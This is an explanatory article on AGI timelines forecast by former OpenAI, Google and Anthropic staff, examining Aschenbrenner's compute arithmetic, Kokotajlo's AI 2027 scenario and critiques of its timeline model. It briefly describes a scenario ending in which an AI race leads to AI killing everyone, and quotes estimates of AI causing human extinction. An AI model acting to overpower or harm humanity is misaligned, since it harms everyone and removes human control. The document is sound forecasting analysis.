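# AGI forecasts by people who left frontier AI companies

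## Who makes these forecasts and why they attract attention

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people. The companies best known for trying to build it are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, through its research arm Google DeepMind; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Companies like these are called frontier labs because they train the most capable models. Over the past few years, several former employees of these labs have said publicly when they expect AGI to arrive. Some say 2027, while others say it will take a decade or more. What should an outsider conclude when someone who has worked at a frontier lab says that AGI is a few years away?

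These forecasts reach large audiences. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts on X accusing the labs of gambling with people's lives. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune ran as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, drew about a million people to its website in the first few weeks, according to an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that interviewed him. Forecasts of slower progress also attract attention. After Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away, Fortune (2025) quoted a chief executive who wrote that if the interview did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would.

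### Three headlines from one belief

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Careful forecasters rarely have a single year in mind. They have a spread of probabilities, and the year that reaches the public depends on which feature of the spread somebody picks out. Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, believes this:

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
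|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 8% | 48% |
| 2031 | 6% | 54% |
| 2032–2036 | 22% | 76% |
| Later, or never | 24% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely single year for AGI (the mode) is 2028. The median is 2031, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The forecaster gives 2027 a 10% chance, and so can say in good faith that AGI could arrive then, the earliest date they find plausible. Journalists could therefore fairly headline the same forecast "AGI could come next year", "insider's best guess for AGI is 2028" or "AGI more likely than not by 2031". They could also truthfully report that the forecaster sees a nearly one in four chance of waiting more than ten years.

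The mode is probably the most misleading figure when given alone. This forecaster calls 2028 the most likely year for AGI but gives a 72% chance that 2028 will end without it. If that happens and nothing else changes, the forecaster should divide each remaining probability by 0.72 so that they add up to 100% again. The median then moves from 2031 to 2034, assuming the 22% is spread evenly across its five years. This shift follows arithmetically from the original forecast, though to outsiders it looks as if the forecaster has backed down.

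When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for an "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress in which AI speeds up AI research, but his median had already slipped to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger and co-author Scott Alexander, disclosed this and reported that other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning there is roughly a one in five chance that events go at least that quickly. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

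William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI working on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In September 2024 he gave a US Senate subcommittee a lower bound, saying it was plausible that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years". *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) contains the whole hearing. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified that many people inside the labs thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could be one to three years away. Senator Richard Blumenthal had mentioned both ranges in his opening remarks, but he called the shorter one "the latest prediction".

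### AGI means different things to different speakers

Saunders took his definition of AGI from OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He explained this as systems that could act on their own for long periods and do most jobs. An opinion piece in Time about the same hearing defined AGI as machines able to learn and perform any cognitive task a human can. That test is harder in that it requires any task rather than most, but easier in that it covers only cognitive tasks, while much economically valuable work is physical. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in a blog post that Karpathy, in the interview where he spoke of a decade, was describing an AI agent that one would treat almost like an employee or an intern.

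Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models until January 2026, thinks the definition of AGI is a personal matter. According to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of one of his podcast interviews, he accepts that models which solve olympiad problems and prove new theorems might already count as AGI for some people. He does not count them because a model that fails at a problem becomes "hopeless pretty quickly" and cannot update its knowledge from the failure. People with different definitions could agree about what every AI system in 2029 will be able to do and still disagree about whether AGI will have arrived.

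In November 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, forecast that AI would be superhuman at AI research in 2027. It also gave a 35–65% chance that by the end of that year AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that the new evidence behind these forecasts concerned only the automation of AI research. Expert-level work in other fields may depend on data from those fields, which takes time to collect. A reader can accept the first forecast and reject the second, but a headline that gives only "2027" doesn't distinguish them.

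### What people inside a lab can see

Staff can know how unreleased models perform, whether a training run went better or worse than planned, what the company means to build next, and what colleagues say privately. Some of this knowledge is mundane, such as whether a training run has started. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its best public model, on 28 August 2026 and told reporters on 8 September. The run's existence was therefore inside knowledge for eleven days.

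No insider sees everything a company does, though. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek described teams that work in silos with defined responsibilities. He said of advertising in ChatGPT, "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models." He did see the results of scaling up reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, which rewards a model for successful answers. He had once expected it to lead straight to AGI, but it turned out less powerful than he had hoped. He now thinks AGI also needs continuous learning and the ability to take in images and other kinds of input. His experience inside the company thus directly affected his forecast, moving his date slightly later.

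Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on vast amounts of data. A pretraining researcher is well placed to notice how much each increase in computing power improves a model. Coxon did this work for three years, nearly all of them at OpenAI, and had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Yet the thread in which he resigned contains no training results. Its inside information is about his colleagues' views. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, and that he hears the same people express fear in private. That is worth knowing, but it is testimony about other people's opinions, which may be wrong.

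A policy researcher, as Kokotajlo was at OpenAI, presumably sees more of the company's plans and internal arguments and fewer of its measurements. OpenAI hired him about a year after he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post that Alexander considers remarkably accurate about the following years. His credentials as a forecaster therefore partly predate the job, although the phrase "former OpenAI researcher" suggests they came from it. In a description that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" as one basis for its forecast, along with trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and earlier forecasting successes.

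Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board for two and a half years while working full-time at a Georgetown University research centre. As a director, she oversaw the company but did not run its experiments. She told the senators that she was drawing on her research, her time on the board and her long acquaintance with AI researchers and executives. This background made her a good source on the range of opinion in the industry. She gave no date of her own and said she did not know how long there was to prepare.

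### The main speakers

Nine of the best-known former staff, in the order in which they left:

| Speaker | Former employer and role | Left | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, head of language-model alignment | January 2021 | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, for AI able to build a Dyson sphere | October 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, vice president and engineering fellow | May 2023 | 5 to 20 years until AI overtakes human intelligence, held with little confidence | May 2023 |
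| William Saunders | OpenAI, alignment researcher | February 2024 | AGI plausible in as little as three years | September 2024 |
| Andrej Karpathy | OpenAI, founding member and researcher | February 2024 | AGI about a decade away | October 2025 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, alignment researcher | April 2024 (dismissed) | AGI plausible by 2027 | June 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, policy researcher | 2024 | Intelligence explosion: mode 2027, median 2028 | April 2025 |
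| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, co-founder and chief scientist | May 2024 | 5 to 20 years until AI learns as well as a person | November 2025 |
| Jerry Tworek | OpenAI, head of reasoning models | January 2026 | AGI likely by 2029 | January 2026 |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI, then Anthropic, pretraining researcher | September 2026 | Things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Few of these forecasts are the same kind of statement. Saunders and Aschenbrenner named a date by which AGI could arrive. Tworek's "likely" implies a median of 2029 or sooner. Christiano gave numerical estimates, but for AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures its energy. AI could do most office work long before it could build one. Hinton and Sutskever gave the same range, but for different milestones, and they made their forecasts two and a half years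 apart.

Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the world is on track for many of the most aggressive scenarios, in which things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027 (Ramkumar, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over 'Out-of-Control' AI Fears*). His entry is therefore not an AGI date. His most repeated line, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, is about danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon that he personally sees a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). That figure is also about danger, and a person could hold that view with a median AGI date of 2028 or 2034.

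"Former" can also mislead, because some of these forecasters still work in AI. Karpathy returned to lab work seven months after his forecast, when he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, as announced in Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Sutskever runs his own AI company, Safe Superintelligence. As of December 2026, none of the dates in the table has passed, so nobody can yet call any of these forecasts simply right or wrong.

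### Witnesses or forecasters?

People take three views of former staff as forecasters. Some think they are especially well placed to judge. Senator Josh Hawley said at the 2024 hearing that the witnesses had seen the technology firsthand and, unlike executives, had no vested interest in sounding optimistic. Others think they are unrepresentative, because most people who work at a lab never resign in public, and those who do may hold stronger views than the colleagues they leave behind. The insiders Toner described, who expected to need 10 or 20 years, seldom make the news. A related suspicion is that frightening talk about AI advertises the product. Coxon denied this and pointed out that he had left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. A third view is that former staff should be judged like any other forecasters, by their arguments and their record.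 Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

The same testimony may draw on both inside knowledge and public information. Saunders told the senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI employees could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, which he knew from working there. When he discussed the three-year timeline for AGI, he cited a new OpenAI model's gold-medal performance in a computer science competition, which the company had announced a few days earlier, seven months after he left.

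## Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the arithmetic behind his forecast, so readers can check most of it without having worked at a lab. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He reasons that the trends that led to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would probably continue for another four years.

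Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian at nineteen, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then worked for the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt, and spent about a year at OpenAI, according to a Fortune profile (2025). At OpenAI he was on the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to align AI systems much smarter than the people supervising them. By the time his essay came out, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned that he relied on a lot of speculation but considered the essay a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley.

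### Two accounts of his dismissal

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Citing a person with knowledge of the matter, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks.

Aschenbrenner told his side two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had sent OpenAI's board a memo in which he said the company's security was too weak, and human resources gave him an official warning for it. Some months later, OpenAI fired him over a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He says the company told him it fired him instead of warning him again because of the memo, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

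OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation", as quoted in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security, including a breach he had alluded to in the interview. In remarks carried by CryptoSlate, she said the company had dealt with that breach and told the board about it before he joined. Both sides treat the alleged leak as the occasion for the dismissal but disagree about whether the memo contributed.

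According to Futurism's *Puppet Masters*, the line in the shared document that OpenAI considered confidential was about planning for AGI by 2027 to 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that he hadn't thought the planning horizon was sensitive, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that sort of thing in public. If he is right about the line, at least some people at OpenAI were already working with the dates that he later derived from publicly available figures.

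### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner starts by measuring how much effective compute grew from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms that get more out of each unit. He counts the growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Aschenbrenner takes his figures for computing power from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that training took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's first chapter, gives the increase as 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Epoch's estimates imply 2,000 times at the low end, so his lower bound is slightly high. The best data on algorithms come from image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given result fell by about half an order of magnitude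 a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms contributed one to two orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

He then projects both trends to the end of 2027:

| Orders of magnitude from | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Next four years at trend | Aschenbrenner's range to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 |
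| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

Aschenbrenner's best guess is that computing power and algorithms will together bring about a 100,000-fold increase over four years, which is more than his own trend rates imply. If each contributes half an order of magnitude a year, the total is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold. He expects two orders from algorithms, so the other three must come from computing power, and three is the top of his range for it. Elsewhere in the essay, he projects that the largest training clusters, the groups of chips that train a single model, will be two orders of magnitude above GPT-4's cluster in about 2026 and three in about 2028, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

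The gap narrows if the count starts earlier. His cluster table begins in 2022, and even a count from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 covers nearly five years, or 4.75 orders of magnitude at one order a year. Five is therefore a defensible figure, though it assumes no delays. If effective compute grows by only three orders by the end of 2027, the bottom of his range, and continues at that pace, it will reach five in the second half of 2030.

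### From chatbot to coworker

The table leaves out what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps that keep a trained model from using what it has learned. Early language models, for example, had to answer hard maths problems without working through the steps. Prompting them to work step by step can improve their results as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4 on tasks requiring independent action. The underlying model completed 5% of them. The version that OpenAI released completed 20%, and better training after the initial run, tools and supporting software raised this to nearly 40%.

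Aschenbrenner expected three further improvements to turn a chatbot into something like a remote employee: reading a company's documents and messages as a new hire does, operating a computer as people do, and thinking for much longer before answering.

Aschenbrenner estimates how much models would gain from thinking for longer. If a person thinks at 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, a 40-hour week is 240,000 tokens, and a few million tokens is several months of work. GPT-4 could make coherent use of only a few hundred, or a few minutes of thought. Going from hundreds to millions would increase the computing power a model spends on an answer by four orders of magnitude. Jones found in 2021 that, in the board game Hex, using 1.2 orders of magnitude more computing power during play could replace about one order of magnitude in training. If language models behaved similarly, four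 more orders of magnitude spent on an answer would be worth a little over three in training, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner argues that the result would be AGI, which he defines as an AI system that could fully automate his or his friends' jobs, meaning the work of an AI researcher or engineer. But in the same chapter he describes it as able to do basically all jobs that people can do remotely. This broader description includes law, accounting and many other occupations for which he presents much less evidence.

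Aschenbrenner never gives a probability. He writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", but also that the error bars are large and progress could stall. He comes closest to giving a distribution in an addendum, where he says that people can reasonably disagree about the median date, but that the most likely single year should fall around the end of this decade. He reasons that we should be uncertain about how much effective compute AGI needs, rather than directly about how many years it will take. If someone thinks the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude, and the world covers five of them in four years, they should expect a 50% chance of AGI within those four years. At the historical pace of improvements in computer chips, 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, the same belief gives only a 10 to 15% chance over ten years. Aschenbrenner argues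 that by the early 2030s, spending will be close to what companies and economies can afford and most one-off gains in chip design will be used up, so AGI could take much longer if it hasn't arrived by then.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner argues that AI that can do AI research would speed up its own improvement. In the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that by 2027 the world's chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and soon at many times human speed. He predicts that these AI researchers would make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, that is five orders of magnitude, about the same as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expects another jump of that size to take AI from the level of a good researcher to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people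 at virtually all intellectual tasks.

Aschenbrenner estimates that a million times more research labour would make progress only ten times faster, because he accepts that the researchers would be short of computing power for experiments. He considers this the most important bottleneck. His friend James Bradbury asked him why, if more researchers are so valuable, tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to progress at the leading labs. Bradbury's answer was that they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other problems and don't know the labs' methods. He also argues that automated researchers could avoid bugs, choose experiments better and test ideas on small models. Colleagues he asked at AI labs agreed that getting experiments right the first time could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

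Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner points out that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient over four years while the relevant research staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If each hundredfold gain needs only ten times more research effort but yields a hundred times more automated researchers, progress can sustain itself. This argument depends heavily on his rough estimate of staff numbers. Forethought later examined the same question with an economic model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and agreed at least that automated researchers would soon far outnumber leading human ones and make AI progress much faster.

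He also gives a slower schedule, which allows for parts of research that are hard to automate. In it, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27 and by three times or more in 2027/28. The tenfold speed-up comes in 2028/29, followed by superintelligence.

### What he took from inside OpenAI

Aschenbrenner used to work at OpenAI, but he says the essay is based on "publicly-available information, my own ideas, general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip". The main calculation does use information that was available to anyone in June 2024. The training figures come from Epoch AI, the price comparisons from companies' published rates and the test results from papers.

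Aschenbrenner relied on gossip and private conversation where published figures ran out. He mentioned rumours of huge chip orders and wrote that all the labs were said to be making big research bets on getting around a shortage of training data. Companies had stopped publishing their results, so he quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had guessed on a podcast that data would not be a blocker. Aschenbrenner's time in the industry therefore probably influenced his confidence that obstacles would be overcome more than it influenced his numbers. Outsiders can recalculate the numbers but have little way to check the basis for his confidence.

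### Where the argument could fail

The extrapolation assumes that another five orders of magnitude of effective compute will produce another jump of the same size. Aschenbrenner compares the last jump to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, and infers that the next will produce something at or above the level of an expert with a PhD. But school levels are a poor measure of AI ability. GPT-4 could pass difficult exams while failing at things most children can do, and he concedes that the comparison is "difficult and flawed". His better evidence is that scores on many tests rise predictably with effective compute. He points out that OpenAI found this regularity in GPT-4's coding performance, across six orders of magnitude, in answer to critics who say it applies only to predicting text. He adds that finding such a pattern usually takes "the right log-log graph". This is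 a weakness, because a measure chosen to fit past results may not show when a model will be able to do a researcher's job.

The supply of data was a more immediate worry. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, while one large crawl of the internet contained perhaps 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Academic work suggested that repeating data helps for a while, but that the benefit has almost disappeared after sixteen repetitions. Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance things stall out". He still expected labs to overcome the shortage by having models practise on problems and learn from their mistakes, as students do with a textbook. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself.

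Something like this happened within months, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. The method overcame the immediate obstacle, but Tworek's disappointment with it is a reason to doubt that it is enough to reach AGI.

Passing tests is also different from doing useful work. Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2025 or 2026 AI would outpace many college graduates. In *Retrospective Book Review*, a reading group that went through the essay a year after publication judged this absolutely true "in terms of homework and exams". An employee also has to remember last month's decisions, notice when a task has changed and finish it without help. Aschenbrenner argues that models already had much of the necessary intelligence and that unhobbling would supply the rest. He admits that if unhobbling fell short,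 we would have "expert chatbots" but no expert coworkers. But almost any remaining failure can count as one more handicap about to disappear. Unhobbling is also the part of the forecast he could measure least convincingly, and without it the AGI date doesn't follow, however fast effective compute grows.

### How the forecasts have fared

Nathan Delisle checked the essay's figures against public data in June 2025. He compared new models with a line rising half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4. xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an order of magnitude above the line, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to a half below it. Algorithmic gains were close to the predicted rate. The largest known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with about 300,000 on the trend. Delisle concluded that the evidence roughly supported the pace. He also counted unhobbling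 as about half an order of magnitude a year, a conversion that he acknowledged was not rigorous and that Aschenbrenner had avoided.

In March 2026 Jamie Harris posted a broader assessment, *How did Leopold do?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's Claude did most of the work, checking the main claims against evidence it found on the web. Google's Gemini reviewed the assessment twice for faults, and Harris supplied the prompts and revised the presentation. The assessment found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the forecast, test scores broadly matched it, and revenue and the government's response were behind. Tools were developing as predicted, but the AI coworker had not arrived by that March. Readers soon persuaded Harris to add a section on competition between the United States and China, and to soften a verdict on revenue that one reader thought harsh. Such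 revisions are a reasonable way to improve a scorecard, but they also show how much the grades depended on the choice of claims.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked Aschenbrenner's technical and political claims against the evidence up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical claims he examined had come true or were on track, including predictions that models would think for longer, that data centres would face an electricity shortage, and that natural gas would be used to relieve it. Most of the political claims had failed so far. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028, with the labs merging into a national project and democratic allies forming a coalition. None of that had happened, and the US had loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which he had expected it to tighten. Dubach argues that extrapolating trends works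 for chips and power stations but works badly for elections and alliances. He also thinks that a diligent reader of industry newsletters and investor presentations could have anticipated most of the technical successes, which again suggests that they owed little to OpenAI's secrets.

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), written with heavy help from AI, gave one outright fail in June 2026. It went to Aschenbrenner's prediction that secrecy about algorithms would make it much harder for open models, which anyone can download, to compete. The best Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the leading labs. One reader objected that this was still too far behind to make the race less urgent. The scorecard relies on Delisle for computing power and partly on Harris for revenue, so its agreement with them on those points adds little evidence.

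The revenue forecast is the easiest to test. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. Aschenbrenner extended that pace, assumed $10 billion by early 2025, and predicted that one big technology company would reach $100 billion from AI by mid-2026. (Three more doublings make $80 billion, so his trend would reach $100 billion a few months after that.) The most generous figure in Harris's assessment was $60 billion, and reports from spring 2026 put OpenAI at about $25 billion and Anthropic at just under $20 billion. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as AI revenue. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists four widely cited figures from 2025 that differ by a factor of 40. The Business Engineer, in *The Shape of The AI Economy* (2026), put revenue from generative AI in mid-2026 at 0.42% of US GDP. With GDP at around $31 trillion,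 that is about $130 billion a year for the whole industry, roughly what Aschenbrenner had expected a single company to earn.

Aschenbrenner's spending forecasts have been more accurate. He forecast about $150 billion of AI investment in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026, which implies some $270 billion for 2025. S&P Global (2026) estimated that companies selling AI infrastructure took in $337 billion in 2025. For 2030, however, S&P expects $1.2 trillion and Aschenbrenner about $8 trillion. He also expected the largest training cluster to draw about a gigawatt in 2026. According to The Business Engineer, the largest data centres have grown about fiftyfold in four years from 20 megawatts, which comes to about a gigawatt. Anthropic's Rainier project has a target of 2.3 gigawatts, though spread over some 30 buildings.

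AI's test results have largely matched Aschenbrenner's predictions. When he wrote, the best AI score on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, was about 60%, compared with about 80% for people with a doctorate in the relevant field. He expected AI to master the test within one or two generations of models, and by May 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.3%. By June, models had also reached about 83% on a benchmark of professional office work and about 80% on a demanding software engineering test.

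Aschenbrenner's central claim is that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by the end of 2027, which is still a year away. Harris thought the claim had looked implausible in the autumn of 2025 but had become more credible by the following spring. The two-year scorecard left it open in June 2026 because nobody had yet demonstrated AI doing research alone from start to finish. Its author promised to mark the claim wrong if AI has not automated a meaningful share of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028, and asked readers to help define "meaningful" before then. Both assessments predate the models of autumn 2026 and the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which gave the same year as Aschenbrenner.

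## Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo began forecasting AGI before he joined OpenAI and has continued since he left, whereas Aschenbrenner's forecast is a single essay. Kokotajlo has published a model, changed his dates several times and graded his own accuracy. He has moved his dates both earlier and later, so the record gives some idea of how much they depend on evidence and how much on his own judgement.

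### What he predicted in 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on to 2026. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly.

In the story, AI companies earn enough in 2023 to recover the cost of training their models within a year or so. By 2025 they have lost interest in making models bigger and instead let them run longer before answering. They also combine several AIs in what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", in which one AI calls on another and a third reviews the work, much as agents do now. In 2026 AI assistants start to do serious economic work, though world economic growth hasn't sped up.

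Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo told her that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was from each technology, and that he was lucky to get the exact years right. They also found a good deal that he got wrong:

| Kokotajlo's prediction | What happened |
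|---|---|
| The US and China are in a full battle over chips by 2024 | The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open | The shortage got worse and most new factories were late |
| AI matches human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| Companies train agents largely on games | They trained agents on maths, coding and web research |
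| AI assistants play video games with their users in 2026 | Processing the images costs too much for the revenue it would bring |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into rival territories by 2026 | Little of this happened |

The last of these was his biggest miss. He had imagined conservatives building their own email, payment and news services because AI had made the mainstream ones so good at steering opinion. He now thinks he was probably wrong, but points out that the people who know how well AI propaganda works have no reason to publish their results.

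Some of the essay's judges are not independent. Alexander praised it on Astral Codex Ten in the post that launched *AI 2027*, which he had co-written with Kokotajlo, and Kokotajlo assessed his own predictions. Some predictions were also too vague to assess, including, as he concedes, those about chip factories. Still, he got the order of the main steps right, from chatbots to models that reason at length to agents, and few people were making such detailed predictions about AI in 2021.

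This success is some reason to take *AI 2027* seriously, but Kokotajlo sees a difference between the two scenarios. *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier one but more technological change. It requires AIs that work together in very large groups, keep learning while they work, and eventually take over the research that improves them.

### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the race to AGI. In mid-2025 the public gets its first AI agents, which can do tasks such as ordering a burrito but often make mistakes. AI starts to automate coding in early 2026. By mid-2026 China's leaders have merged the country's AI projects and begun to buy far more chips for them, but Chinese models remain about six months behind OpenBrain's.

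In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has an AI in March 2027 that programs better than its best engineers. The AI speeds up research on its successors, each successor speeds it up further, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has superintelligence. The scenario has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people survive. The authors added the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from similar premises. They said that they aimed for predictive accuracy and that the scenario was not a recommendation.

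The team chose 2027 before it had done most of its modelling. Kokotajlo says they chose it because it was his own median forecast when they started. He had based that forecast partly on arguments about how much companies would gain from training AI to act independently, and partly on a crude early version of one of the models the team went on to publish. The finished models and new evidence later moved the date to 2028, but the team used the models more to check his date than to set it.

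### How the first model reached its dates

The timeline model forecast when a leading lab would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolated time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR had found that horizons were growing exponentially. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and their central estimate of its doubling time was 4.5 months.

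They then had to decide what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland put it at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. They also gave roughly equal weight to two kinds of growth. In one, the horizon keeps doubling every 4.5 months. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. With 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year, the central estimates give these waiting times from spring 2025:

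| Horizon needed | Doublings | If each takes 4.5 months | If each is 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Whether doubling times shrink or stay constant matters more than the choice of threshold. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet AI reaches it only eight months later if doubling times shrink, compared with more than two years later if they stay constant.

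The model added a few months to these figures for the AI to become cheap, then shortened the total to account for AI's growing help with research. It repeated the calculation many times with randomly varied estimates to produce a spread of dates.

The forecasters preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, and extends time horizons from there. It then adds time for AI to learn to handle parts of real work that benchmarks leave out, such as very large codebases. In the central case, these gaps added about two years, before accounting for AI's help.

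### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined and criticized the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One criticism concerned the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Under its formula, any number of doublings takes at most 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon before 2030 whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

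titotal also ran the model backwards. If it was right, AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic research by only 3 to 30%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that a graph the authors had been sharing, which showed an accelerating trend in time horizons, didn't come from the model. And although the write-up of the second method fitted a curve to AI's scores on RE-Bench, the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

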